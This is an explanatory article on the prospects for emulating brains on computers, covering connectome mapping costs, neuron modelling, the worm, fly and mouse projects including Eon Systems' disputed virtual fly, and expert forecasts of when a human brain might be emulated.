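The scan produces a stack of grey pictures, and a computer has to work out which patches in successive pictures belong to the same cell. Tracing software makes two kinds of mistake, splits, which break one neuron into pieces, and merges, which join two separate neurons.

Rare mistakes add up because axons are so long. If each image covers 20 nanometres of depth, an axon one millimetre long passes through 50,000 images. If the software made one mistake per 50,000 images on average, it would trace only about 37% of such axons without error. Many human axons are far longer than a millimetre, and some run from the brain to the lower spine.

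People correct the mistakes by hand, a task called proofreading. A fruit fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes and a complex mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more, according to Schons. Proofreaders spent more than 3.5 hours on each human neuron in a sample of about one cubic millimetre removed during epilepsy surgery. The first release of the data contained 104 proofread cells out of about 16,000. Most of these neurons presumably extended beyond the sample, so a whole one would take longer. Even at 3.5 hours each, 86 billion neurons would take 300 billion hours, or a year's full-time work for 150 million people.

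The labour of proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per rodent neuron. At that rate, proofreading the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost about $86 trillion.

| Cost per neuron | Where the figure comes from | Cost for 86 billion neurons |
|---|---|---|
| $16,500 | First worm connectome, 1986 | $1,400 trillion |
| $1,000 | Proofreading a rodent neuron today | $86 trillion |
| $100 | Recent maps of small animals | $8.6 trillion |
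| $12.50 | Rodent figure after an 80-fold saving | $1.1 trillion |
| $1.16 | What a $100 billion budget allows | $100 billion |
| about 1 cent | What a $1 billion budget allows | $1 billion |

The estimate of $1,000 per rodent neuron may be too high. Wellcome expected proofreading a mouse brain to cost $7 billion to $21 billion, or $100 to $300 for each of its 70 million neurons. At that price, a human brain would still cost about $9 trillion to $26 trillion. Since 1986, the price of reconstructing a neuron has fallen 165-fold in small animals, where it has fallen furthest. To map a human brain for $1 billion, the price would have to fall about 86,000-fold further from the $1,000 rodent estimate.

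### Cheaper ways to trace

Most of that money pays people to recognise patterns in pictures, which machine learning has become very good at. In 2025 Google Research released PATHFINDER, a program that reduces the human work of proofreading by a factor of about 80, according to Schons. Its neural network learned how real neurons branch and curve from thousands of examples that people had already checked. When the tracing software is about to join two fragments, the network scores how plausible the resulting neuron looks. PATHFINDER can then reject many bad joins that a person would otherwise have to find.

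If all of that saving carried over to cost, the price per neuron would fall from $1,000 to $12.50. That is close to Schons's target of $10, which would allow a mouse brain to be mapped for $1 billion. At $12.50 a neuron, mapping a human brain would still cost about $1.1 trillion, so PATHFINDER alone isn't enough.

Another approach is to make neurons easier to tell apart before software traces them. E11 Bio, a nonprofit research organisation, uses viruses to deliver genes for 18 proteins into brain tissue. Each neuron makes its own random combination of these proteins, which serves as a barcode that can be read with antibodies. If the software loses an axon at a damaged slice, it can search for the same barcode on the other side. In a sample of mouse hippocampus, automatic tracing was eight times as accurate with barcodes as with single-colour labelling, and the barcodes made it possible to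 match fragments across gaps of hundreds of micrometres.

Eighteen proteins that are each present or absent give 2¹⁸ combinations, or about 262,000, so many human neurons would share a barcode, but software can usually tell two neurons apart if they are in different places. With 25 proteins, there would be about 33 million barcodes. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that about 10 million of the roughly 80 billion neurons in a human brain would then share a barcode with a neuron they connect to.

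Delivering the genes is a bigger obstacle. One of the better viruses for reaching the brain through the bloodstream enters 5 to 20% of brain cells. Neurons also have to be alive to make the proteins, so a human volunteer would have to accept the medical risk of letting viruses carry foreign genes throughout their brain some time before dying.

Researchers read the barcodes with expansion microscopy, which could also replace the electron microscope. They form a gel throughout a piece of brain tissue, break down the structures that hold the tissue rigid, and add water. The gel swells, and the molecules attached to it move apart while keeping their arrangement. After repeated rounds, the tissue can be 20 times as wide. Two points that were originally 12.5 nanometres apart are then 250 nanometres apart, far enough for an ordinary light microscope to distinguish them.

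So far the method is slow. One team took 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex in enough detail to trace every neuron in it. At that speed, a human brain would take almost 900,000 microscope-years, longer than with electron microscopy. But the team used a standard laboratory microscope. A newer design, which costs $175,000 to $250,000, collects voxels 56 times as fast, though at a resolution much too coarse for tracing. If engineers could make it collect voxels just as fast at the finer resolution, the total would drop to about 16,000 microscope-years. Buying enough microscopes to finish in one year would then cost at most about $4 billion.

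Nobody has tried expansion on anything close to a human brain. Swelling it 20-fold in every direction would turn 1.2 litres of tissue into nearly 10,000 litres of gel, and the gel would have to swell evenly, because distortion makes neurons harder to trace. Schons assumes that proofreading will soon be almost fully automated and still estimates that the first human map would cost about $100 billion and later ones tens of billions. Elsewhere in the essay, he estimates only tens of billions for the entire first human emulation, though that figure could be off by a factor of ten or more, so he must also expect scanning to get cheaper.

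He may be right. In 2022, processing a scan of a mouse brain would have taken 226 years on 1,000 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that also run AI. By late 2025, better software and hardware had cut that to one or two years. But these gains apply only to mapping the wiring. A model also needs recordings of living human neurons, and no comparable gains are in sight for those.

### Fitting and running the model

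A simple model of a neuron treats it as a leaky container for electrical charge:

τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R·I

Here V is the neuron's voltage, and I is the current arriving through its synapses. With no input, the voltage returns to its resting value, V_rest, at a speed that depends on τ. R determines how much the input raises the voltage. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the model neuron fires a spike and resets. More detailed models divide each neuron into compartments and track the channels through which charged particles cross its membrane.

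Every neuron needs its own values for τ, R and the threshold, and every synapse needs a strength. Modellers fit these numbers by adjusting them until the model's activity matches recordings. At 10,000 numbers per neuron, a model of a human brain would need 860 trillion. Schons puts the largest AI models of late 2025 at around a trillion, and AI companies had most of the internet to fit theirs to. With only sparse recordings from a brain, many different sets of numbers would match the data equally well but give different predictions about what the brain does next.

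Running the model is the part computers can almost do already. Schons estimates that a human brain made of very simple neurons would need 1 to 3 petabytes of memory (a petabyte is a thousand terabytes) and about 10 exaFLOP/s, or 10 billion billion arithmetic operations a second. The speed estimate is rough, because his own allowance of 1 to 10 million operations a second per neuron gives less than one exaFLOP/s for 86 billion neurons. A large data centre can supply either speed.

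Memory is the tighter constraint, because a model brain has many synapses and does very little arithmetic with each one. The human neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, has about 164 trillion synapses. At 16 bytes each, enough to store four ordinary numbers, they would fill 2.6 petabytes. A program that updated all of them every tenth of a millisecond would have to read 26 exabytes a second, and the processors would be idle most of the time until data arrived.

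A program can save work by leaving a synapse alone until a spike reaches it, then calculating how it would have changed in the meantime. Human cortical neurons often average only 0.5 to 4 spikes a second, so this avoids most of the reading from memory. The synapses still have to fit in memory, and one of the largest GPUs of 2025 had 288 gigabytes. Storing 1 to 3 petabytes of synapse data would take about 3,500 to 10,400 of these GPUs. Schons thinks a human brain would need about 20,000 GPUs in practice.

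Once a simulated brain is spread across thousands of chips, spikes have to travel between them. Real neurons send signals over short distances along billions of fibres at once, whereas the chips share a limited number of cables. When researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,012 GPUs, 5 minutes of brain time took about 10 hours to compute, mainly because the chips were waiting for messages from one another.

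The Fudan model shows that the hardware is getting close, but it isn't an emulation. The researchers estimated its connections from an MRI scan of one of the team, the mathematician Jianfeng Feng, and gave each neuron a fraction of the synapses a real one has. They tuned the model until its activity resembled a brain scan, and reached a correlation of 0.75 across the cortex. But each point in the scan averages a huge number of neurons, so the result is little evidence that any single neuron behaved correctly.

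### What the wiring leaves out

Electron microscope images show the shape of a synapse but very little of its chemistry. The same chemical messenger can excite one neuron and inhibit another, depending on the receiving cell's receptor proteins, and different receptors look alike in the images. Glia, the cells that surround neurons, also influence how neurons behave. Neuromodulators such as dopamine and serotonin change how whole groups of neurons respond. Some signalling molecules act over long periods, and a wiring map doesn't show where they go. Chemists have found 500 to 850 short protein fragments called peptides in the mouse brain, about half of them classical signalling molecules, but researchers have reliable sensors for only 12 to 15 neuromodulators and signalling peptides.

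The cost also depends on which details an emulation needs, which is still unsettled. With expansion microscopy, technicians can stain for particular proteins and have mapped more than 20 in the same piece of tissue. But each extra round of staining means imaging the tissue again, so scanning a brain with hundreds of labels would cost far more than scanning it with ten. Researchers would also have to choose the labels before scanning. If they later found they had missed an important protein, they might have no tissue left to stain.

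Nobody can record a whole human brain, so Zanichelli and colleagues propose inferring how neurons behave from their structure. Researchers would train a model on data from worms, fish and flies to predict a neuron's behaviour from its shape, connections and proteins, then apply it to human tissue.

Schons himself calls the approach speculative, but it has some early support. The team that traced mouse cortex with expansion microscopy also trained software to predict where certain synaptic proteins were from the tissue's structure alone, and the predictions were accurate on tissue it had not seen. However, knowing where a protein is falls far short of knowing how strongly a synapse acts. Rules learned in small animals may also fail in people. Primate neurons, for instance, receive two to five times fewer synaptic inputs than mouse neurons.

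### The rules by which synapses change

Synapses change with use, and neuroscientists think that much of learning consists of such changes. One well-known rule depends on timing. If a spike arrives at a synapse just before the receiving neuron fires, the synapse gets stronger, and if it arrives just afterwards, the synapse gets weaker:

Δw = A₊ e^(−Δt/τ₊) when the input comes first (Δt > 0)

Δw = −A₋ e^(Δt/τ₋) when the input comes second (Δt < 0)

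Δw is the change in the synapse's strength, and Δt is the time from the incoming spike to the neuron's own spike. The A values set the size of the largest change, and the τ values set how quickly the effect fades as the time between the two spikes grows.

Suppose researchers reproduced every connection in a brain correctly but had no rules for changing them. Much of what a person does in any given minute relies on existing connections, so a model with fixed synapses might still recognise a face, recall the name that goes with it and answer a question. Continued firing could keep the question in mind long enough to answer it, but once the firing died down, the model would retain nothing of the conversation. People with severe amnesia have a similar memory loss, although many of them can still learn new skills, and the model could not. Any estimate of how long the model would keep behaving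 sensibly is a guess, but minutes are more plausible than days.

The equations above describe what happens in particular laboratory experiments. They are much less certain to hold in a brain during everyday life, since sleep, stress hormones and drugs all affect what people remember. Brains also grow new synapses and lose old ones over days and weeks, which the timing rule doesn't cover.

Scanning can't easily reveal the missing rules because it destroys the tissue, so it gives only one picture of each synapse. Learning the rule requires at least two pictures and a record of what happened between them. Zanichelli and colleagues say that the field largely can't track changes in the wiring reliably. One alternative is to grow human neurons in a dish, stimulate them in different ways and examine them after different delays. These experiments can use huge numbers of cells, but neurons in a dish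 have no body, sleep or life experience, so their rules may not be the ones an emulation needs.

There is no agreed list of what to measure about synaptic change, so nobody can say how much the work would cost or how far along it is. This gap is more worrying than the price of proofreading, because engineers know what a correct tracing of a neuron looks like and can measure how fast the errors are falling.

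### A human brain, or one person's brain

Much of this becomes easier if the aim is to emulate a generic human brain. Researchers could take the wiring from one donor, the chemistry from another and recordings of activity from hundreds of patients, and fill any gaps with averages. The emulation would only have to behave like a human being, not like a particular person. Schons expects the first emulations to be generic because no single brain will supply enough data.

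A copy of a particular person can't use tissue from other donors in the same way, because memories presumably depend on which synapses that person has and how strong they are. If a slab of tissue tears during cutting, a generic emulation can use the same region from someone else, but a personal one would lose whatever that tissue held. The rules by which synapses change are probably similar enough between people that researchers would have to discover them only once, but small errors in those rules would matter more in a copy. It might start out much like the original and then learn and react a little differently every day, until its friends no longer recognised it.

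A copy would also be harder to check. Friends could question it about shared memories, and researchers could compare its activity with any recordings of the person's brain made while they were alive. Those recordings would cover only a few hundred or a few thousand neurons, and researchers couldn't make more because the scan would have destroyed the brain.

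## What do the worm, the fly and the mouse show?

Researchers can come close to checking a small animal's emulated brain against the original neuron by neuron, a check nobody could make for a human brain. They can map every neuron in the animal, record many of them while it behaves, and test a model's predictions on as many animals as they like. If mapping a brain and running the map on a computer is a sound method, it should work on a worm or a fly first.

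### Forty years with the worm's wiring diagram

*C. elegans*, a transparent worm about a millimetre long, has 302 neurons. Biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986 and have since mapped about ten individual worms, of both sexes and at several stages of development. The living worm explores, gathers with others where food is plentiful and learns to associate smells with experiences. No computer model reproduces all of this behaviour convincingly. Sceptics ask how anyone can hope to emulate the 86 billion neurons in a human brain when 40 years haven't been enough for 302. Schons calls this a common objection to his field.

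OpenWorm, a project of the 2010s, combined the wiring diagram with models of the worm's body and of its ion channels, the pores that let charge in and out of a cell. In BAAIWorm, a newer model by researchers in China, simulated neurons move a simulated body, the movement changes what the worm senses, and the new sensory signals go back to the neurons. This virtual worm can crawl. Schons describes the behaviour of both models as limited and often inaccurate, though he thinks the projects achieved a lot with little money.

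Like any wiring map, the worm's leaves out the strength and chemistry of the connections. Most of the worm's neurons also vary their voltage smoothly instead of firing spikes, so the simplest spiking models suit them badly. Davy Deng, a doctoral student who works on worm emulation, concludes in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that a wiring diagram alone "does not contain sufficient information to simulate a brain". He wants to add the chemistry of each connection and recordings of the whole animal as it behaves.

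Those recordings are hard to get. The best ones cover about half the worm's neurons for a few minutes, and only in worms that can't move. In worms that are free to crawl, the share drops below a third. Each active neuron appears in the recording as a glowing dot, and software has to work out which dot is which from one frame to the next. But the worm's head is 50 micrometres wide and swings nearly twice that distance every second, while the body bends into waves, circles and omega shapes. According to Schons, no current algorithm can follow these movements.

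Schons takes this to mean that the worm is hard to record, and that a larger animal may be easier. That explains the delay well enough, but it is less reassuring about the human brain, where researchers would also have a map and very few recordings, much as the worm's modellers have had since 1986. The worm is therefore evidence against any plan that relies on wiring alone. It is weak evidence about a plan that combines wiring, chemistry and recordings, because nobody has yet had all three for a whole worm.

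### A fly brain that responds to sugar

Researchers have got further with wiring alone in the fruit fly. In October 2024 the FlyWire Consortium published the connectome of an adult fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. That year Philip Shiu and colleagues turned it into a working model. They gave every neuron the same simple leaky-container equation and set the strength of each connection by counting its synapses. To decide whether a connection excites or inhibits, they used software that predicts a neuron's chemical messenger from electron microscope images.

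The researchers then switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons and watched where the activity went. If it reached the motor neuron that extends the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube, the model predicted that the fly would try to eat. They compared the neurons that became active with recordings from real flies. In living flies, they also used light to switch on neurons that the model had linked to feeding, to see whether the flies responded. When they stimulated the model's touch sensors in the antennae, activity spread to neurons already known to control grooming. Schons says the firing patterns matched real ones "to a reasonable degree".

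This is impressive because nobody had trained the model to feed or groom. But both behaviours are reflexes with fairly short routes from a sense organ to a muscle, which is where a wiring map should be most useful. Schons adds that most of the virtual brain was silent during the feeding test, so that it wouldn't interfere. The model has no hormones, learning or hunger, although a starving fly and a well-fed one react differently to the same drop of sugar. It is better at showing which neurons sugar can affect than at predicting what a particular fly will do next.

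Janne Lappalainen and colleagues took a different approach to the fly's visual system. They built a network with the fly's wiring across 64 cell types, then adjusted the unknown values until the network could detect motion. The activity of its neurons matched recordings from dozens of experiments. This is encouraging for bigger brains because knowledge of what a circuit is for can replace some of the missing recordings. But Ila Fiete, a neuroscientist at MIT, points out in the McGovern Institute article that nobody knows exactly what most brain circuits do.

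### Eon Systems' virtual fly

In March 2026 Michael Andregg, who runs the San Francisco start-up Eon Systems, posted *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* on social media. The post called the fly "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy", and millions of people saw the claim. In the company's video, a virtual fly walks towards slices of banana, stops to clean dust off itself, and eats, while a cloud of dots in the shape of a fly's brain flickers beside it.

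Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explained how it worked. Shiu, by then the company's head of engineering, and his colleagues had connected his brain model to NeuroMechFly, a virtual body with 87 joints that other researchers had built from X-ray scans of a fly. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes sensory events to the brain model, reads the activity of a few output neurons and converts it into commands for the body.

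| In the video | What the brain model did | What other software did |
|---|---|---|
| Walking and turning | Activity in a few output neurons set speed and direction | A controller trained to imitate real flies moved the six legs |
| Grooming | Touch signals from virtual dust reached neurons that trigger grooming | A controller moved the forelegs over the antennae |
| Eating | Taste signals reached a motor neuron for the proboscis | The virtual body carried out the movement |

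In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the ventral nerve cord, the insect's version of a spinal cord, turn the brain's commands into leg movements. Eon's fly has none of them. Its brain model also controls the body through a handful of neurons, whereas a real brain uses more than 1,000. In its post, Eon calls the visual activity "decorative" because it barely affects what the fly does, and acknowledges that the team chose the links between neurons and movements by hand, somewhat arbitrarily. Eon also warns against treating the demonstration as proof that structure alone can produce a fly's full range of behaviour.

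*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a critique on the online forum LessWrong, argues that three rules could have produced nearly the same video: groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk. That seems right. The brain model may have been doing something more interesting, but a viewer couldn't tell from how the fly walked.

Neuroscientists outside the company criticised the announcement. In *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026), an article for The Verge, Alexander Bates of Harvard Medical School said that Eon should have compared the fly with real data using clearly defined measures. Neither the announcement nor the later post explains what the 91% refers to. "Also, the fly does not fly," Bates added. Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University said the company was "not even close" to capturing a fly's whole brain. Carboncopies, a foundation that supports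 research on brain emulation, says outward behaviour isn't enough and wants evidence that activity inside the model's circuits matches known biological patterns.

Andregg stood by the claim and told The Verge that uploading comes in levels. The LessWrong critique objects that, by this standard, Shiu's 2024 model was already a partial upload, as is any model that uses real wiring. Shiu said in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that the fly isn't "a full blown copy" and that he would rather call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

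A team led by Bing Wen Brunton at the University of Washington answered Eon with a deliberately absurd experiment. They connected a simulation of the worm's 302 neurons to a virtual fly body, trained an artificial network to translate between the two, and got the fly body to walk. The Transmitter reports that Eon used the same training method, deep reinforcement learning, but Eon's post describes controllers trained by imitation and links set by hand. The experiment may therefore not copy what Eon did. Even so, it shows that getting a virtual fly body to walk is poor evidence that the fly brain controlling it works.

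Scientists who reviewed *The digital sphinx*, Brunton's paper, for the journal eLife agreed with the warning but found gaps in the experiment. One said the paper suggests that a randomly connected network would have worked just as well, but the team hadn't tried one. Another noted that worms also move rhythmically, so the training might have found something useful in the worm's circuits. Rerunning the program with scrambled connections would settle much of this, and the same test on Eon's fly would show how much the fly's wiring contributes. None of this undermines Shiu's 2024 predictions about feeding, because they came directly from his model, without a trained network in between.

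Better maps have since appeared, including one of the fly's entire nervous system that Nature published in June 2026. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* describes local circuits that coordinate behaviour together, which makes the missing nerve cord in Eon's fly look like a more serious omission. Then a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with over 166,000 neurons, started a craze. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reports that engineers used it to play the video games Doom and Super Mario 64.

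In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) looked into how such demonstrations work. Most of those whose code he could find don't run the full loop from sensation to movement. The one that plays Beat Saber, a rhythm game, has overlearned a single track and makes little use of what the fly sees. The maps are more useful than the games because they could let modellers replace a ready-made walking controller with the fly's own leg circuits.

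### A zebrafish recorded and then scanned

The larval zebrafish may be the best test of the three small animals. It is transparent and has about 100,000 neurons. Researchers have recorded about 80% of its brain, a larger share than in any other animal. A collaboration between Harvard, Google and the Janelia research campus in Virginia recorded more than 70,000 neurons in one larva while it performed behavioural tasks, then scanned the same larva's brain with an electron microscope. The project took hundreds of attempts and has cost more than $10 million since 2019.

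Using a single fish matters because no two brains are wired identically. If the recordings came from one larva and the map from another, a wrong prediction could be due to a bad model or just to differences between the fish. With both from the same animal, modellers can test whether a neuron's connections explain that same neuron's activity.

In March 2025 the team released the recordings as ZAPBench, a public forecasting test in which a program receives a stretch of the fish's brain activity and has to predict what comes next. The first entries treated the data as a set of time series or as a three-dimensional video. A program could do well on the test without any information about the wiring, but it would then be a simulation of the fish's brain, not an emulation. The more telling test will be whether predictions improve when programs also get the connectome. Schons expected the full map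 in 2026, though proofreading was still going on when he wrote.

Existing zebrafish models are much narrower. One, simZFish, reproduces how a larva responds to the motion it sees around it, and has controlled a swimming robot.

### A cubic millimetre of mouse, and the other 99.8%

The largest piece of mouse brain that researchers have densely reconstructed is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the whole brain. MICrONS, a project funded by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, produced the reconstruction and also recorded neural activity in the same tissue. The block contains about 120,000 neurons, nearly as many as a whole fly brain, but software found 523 million synapses in it, around ten times the fly's total. Proofreaders have checked only a small fraction of the neurons. Many axons enter the block from outside or leave it, so a model of the block alone would lack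 much of its input.

Estimates of how long it will take to map the rest of the mouse brain differ widely. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that a full map would take up to 17 years. According to the McGovern Institute's 2026 article, researchers expect it to take another 10 to 15 years, until 2036 to 2041. Schons wrote in the same year that recent advances could make a full map possible in about five years for $100 million.

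Schons describes what a well-funded project could do if expansion microscopy, protein barcodes and AI proofreading all worked at full scale, whereas the McGovern Institute gives a date by which researchers expect the map to exist, without showing the reasoning. Publicly funded work is proceeding at closer to the slower pace. A programme that the US National Institutes of Health launched in 2023 aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033.

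The $100 million also looks too low. Spread over 70 million neurons, that is $1.43 each, well below the $12.50 that the proofreading program PATHFINDER might make possible. Later in the same essay, Schons puts the cost of the first mouse connectome in the "low hundreds of millions", even with proofreading almost fully automated.

His figure for PATHFINDER's speed, 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour, offers another check:

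500,000,000,000 µm³ ÷ 67,200 µm³ per hour ≈ 7.4 million hours

If those are hours of human work, they amount to about 3,700 full-time years, or some 740 people working for five years. At $20 an hour, the labor would cost about $150 million, not including microscopes. If they are computer hours, the job is much easier because many machines can share it. Either way, five years is better read as a best case than as a forecast. According to The Verge, Eon wants to emulate a mouse brain within two years, which is before any of these schedules would produce a map of one.

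Even with a finished map, modellers would lack recordings for most of the mouse brain. Schons thinks robust recording of the whole brain may not come until late this century, if at all. Modelling the mouse will therefore be a serious test of whether rules learned in worms, fish and flies can replace measurements nobody can make.

### Why Fudan's 86 billion neurons weren't a human brain

Fudan University's 2024 simulation had as many neurons as a human brain and ran at 1/120 of real speed. Its slowness doesn't affect whether it was an emulation, since a copy of a brain can be faithful even if it takes two hours to simulate one minute of thought.

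The problem is the model's wiring, which the researchers estimated from Jianfeng Feng's MRI scan. Such a scan can suggest how strongly two brain regions are connected, but it can't show which neuron connects to which, so no synapse in the model corresponds to a particular synapse in Feng's head. The model's neurons also average only 600 synapses each, which Schons estimates is five to ten times too few.

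The Fudan model simulates single neurons and synapses, but most of its internal causes at that level are invented, so it doesn't qualify as an emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues class human-scale simulations like this one as feasibility tests.

The Fudan model has about 600,000 times as many neurons as Shiu's fly model. But with the fly model, a researcher can predict what a particular neuron will do when the fly tastes sugar, then check the prediction against the matching neuron in a living fly. Nobody could do that with the Fudan model, because its individual neurons have no counterparts in Feng's brain.

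## When do experts expect a human brain to run on a computer, and how good are such forecasts?

Nobody has yet emulated even a worm's brain, so any date for a human one is a guess about work that has barely started. In *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed neuroscientists, whose median estimate for a human brain was around 2125. People who work on emulation or invest in it tend to predict dates well before 2100. The gap is partly real disagreement and partly a result of the forecasts being about different events.

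### What 312 neuroscientists expected

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues ran their survey between August and October 2024, mainly to learn how neuroscientists think the brain stores long-term memories. They wrote to people who had published on engrams, the physical traces that memories leave in the brain, and to people who had presented work at COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience.

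| Group | Working email addresses | Responses | Response rate | Finished the survey | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engram researchers | 273 | 33 | 12.1% | 25 | $75 |
| COSYNE neuroscientists | 3,830 | 279 | 7.3% | 205 | $20 |

The researchers defined a whole brain emulation as a digital brain that would "replicate the internal causal structure of the original brain so closely" that nobody could tell its behaviour from the original's. They then asked by which year such an emulation would exist for at least one worm, one mouse and one human. Respondents gave three years for each species, the ones by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident. The medians were:

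| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The typical respondent saw a one in ten chance of a human emulation by 2075, within the lifetime of many people alive today. The date of 2125 is imprecise because respondents had to choose from a list that ran in ten-year steps to 2095 and then included only 2125, 2150, 2200 and "Never". Anyone with a year between about 2110 and 2137 in mind would have picked 2125.

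The dates came near the end of a survey that was mostly about memory. 70.5% of respondents agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in which neurons connect and how strongly. About 46% thought that someone could in principle read a memory from a static picture of the brain that showed every biomolecule, and 32% did not.

The researchers then described aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, which fixes a brain with chemicals and cools it into a glass-like solid, and told respondents to assume it had gone perfectly. The median respondent gave a 41% chance that such a brain would hold enough information to decode at least some long-term memories. For a full emulation that reproduced the animal's memories, the median was 40% if scientists had recordings only from other members of the species, and 62% if they also had recordings from that animal's own brain cells.

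The 41% is a poor summary of opinion on decoding memories, because the answers clustered around roughly 10% and 75%. In *How likely is brain preservation to work*, Andrew McKenzie, one of the survey's authors, concludes that most of the doubters think structure isn't enough and that researchers would also have to record each brain in action. He thinks such recordings are very unlikely to be needed, since long-term memories survive cardiac arrest. The survey paper cites similar evidence from surgery in which doctors cool patients until the brain's electrical activity stops, yet the patients still remember their lives afterwards. This is good evidence that memories don't depend on continuous activity, but it doesn't show that a preserved brain keeps every detail that matters, or that anyone will learn to read it.

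Press coverage simplified the results. Gizmodo's *This Survey Asked Neuroscientists If Memories Can Be Extracted From the Dead* presented 40% as the chance of ever emulating a human brain, but that figure was the probability that a preserved brain would contain enough information to make an emulation possible in theory. The median respondent was 90% confident that a human brain would be emulated by some method by 2200.

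Respondents' 90% confidence that someone will succeed within two centuries is hard to reconcile with the 62% chance they gave that a complete map plus recordings would be enough. They may have expected scientists to find other kinds of measurement, or they may have assumed success when answering the date question and estimated only the timing. Some described their own answers as "wild speculation" in comments.

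### Who answered, and who was asking

Only about one in 13 of the neuroscientists invited responded. The invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so nobody could have chosen to take part because of their views on mind uploading. But 82 of the 312 respondents didn't finish, and the results could be skewed if some gave up when they reached the stranger questions. The researchers found no significant differences in age, education, publications or type of research between people who finished and people who stopped after the opening questions, but they couldn't compare opinions that the second group never gave.

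The choice to survey COSYNE attendees may matter more, because they build mathematical models of brains and might find it easier than other neuroscientists to imagine a brain as a program. The engram researchers gave a median probability of 30% for decoding memories from a preserved brain, compared with 50% for the COSYNE group. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.10), but with so few engram researchers, the survey could easily have missed a real difference.

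All three authors have ties to brain preservation. McKenzie works for Oregon Brain Preservation, a nonprofit that offers the service. Emil Kendziorra runs Tomorrow Biostasis, a company that preserves people after death in the hope of reviving them. Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston wrote a book subtitled *How and Why We Should Abolish Death*. Their funding came from CryoDAO, which supports cryopreservation research and has Kendziorra on its board.

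These interests matter more for the 40% figure than for the dates. A preservation company can accept a revival date of 2125, because its customers can wait, but it needs people to believe that a preserved brain still contains the person's memories. Zeleznikow-Johnston later summarised the survey in *According to doctors, how feasible is preserving the dying for future revival?* by saying that such a brain "could eventually be uploaded", though the question was about emulation and did not cover whether the person would survive. But the survey's questions were published in full, so critics can check the wording.

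### A model built from guesses

Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap for brain emulation, split the problem into parts and guessed how long each would take, instead of asking people for a date. His *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014) draws random values for the things nobody knows, works out the result, and repeats this 100,000 times to see how widely the results vary.

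In each run, an emulation arrives when the slowest of three requirements is ready:

T_emulation = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)

For the hardware, the program first picks how much biological detail an emulation needs. The most likely level is a detailed model of each neuron's electrical behaviour, but some runs need more detail and some less. This sets C, the computing power required. The program also picks a budget B for computing, between $1 million and $1 billion. The hardware is ready in the first year t when

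M(t) × B ≥ C

where M(t) is the computing power that a dollar buys. Sandberg estimated M(t) from historical data and assumed that progress would eventually level off.

The other two requirements are scanning and turning the scans into a running model. For scanning, the program picks a year within the following 30 years for serious work to begin, and developing a working scanner then takes about ten years, give or take ten. The time needed to turn scans into a running model varies much more, with a standard deviation of 30 years, because Sandberg saw no good way to estimate how long an open scientific problem takes to solve.

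He ran the model with two sets of data on the past price of computing:

| Result | Koh and Magee's data (main version) | Nordhaus's data |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that never produce an emulation | 20% | 51% |
| Median date, if one arrives | 2064 | 2059 |
| Middle half of the dates | 2053–2080 | 2047–2074 |
| Hardware ready last | 56% | 32% |
| Scanning ready last | 8% | 17% |
| Neuroscience ready last | 35% | 51% |

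The median of 2064 counts only the runs in which emulation arrives. Including the failed runs moves the median in the main version to somewhere between 2064 and 2080. With the other data, more than half the runs fail, so the median result is that emulation never happens. Sandberg warns against treating the share of failures as a serious estimate. He assumed that scanning and neuroscience would eventually succeed, so every failure comes from computers that never get fast enough.

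He describes the results as mostly a combination of his own guesses, and some of those now look optimistic. Scanning was the last requirement to be met in only 8% of runs, although the Wellcome Trust allowed up to 17 years for a mouse brain alone. The hardware guess may be too pessimistic, because a government or a large AI company could spend far more than $1 billion on computing. The model's main advantage over a survey is that anyone who disagrees can change a number and run it again.

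### Different dates for different events

Schons puts the first human brain emulation in the late 2040s, provided someone first emulates an animal with fewer than a million neurons. He calls this timeline optimistic and gives error bars of "20 to 50 years", which would push the date to between the late 2060s and the late 2090s. His date is for a generic human brain, while the survey asked neuroscientists about the harder task of making a copy that behaves like one particular brain.

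That difference can't explain the whole gap, because it hardly matters for small animals. Schons thinks an accurate emulation of a fruit fly or a larval zebrafish could arrive within three to eight years, whereas the median neuroscientist expected even a worm to take until 2045. For the mouse, Schons suggests the 2030s, with perhaps ten years' delay, compared with 2065 in the survey. He is more optimistic about the speed of the work, partly because he assumes industrial-scale funding.

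In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in Seattle, wrote that scientists now see human emulation as "a matter of when, not if", and likely a few decades away. This adds little independent support for Schons's date, because the article draws on the report that Schons led, and its main scientific source, Anton Arkhipov, co-wrote it. The claim that scientists now agree is also hard to reconcile with a survey in which so many respondents doubted that the necessary information could be captured.

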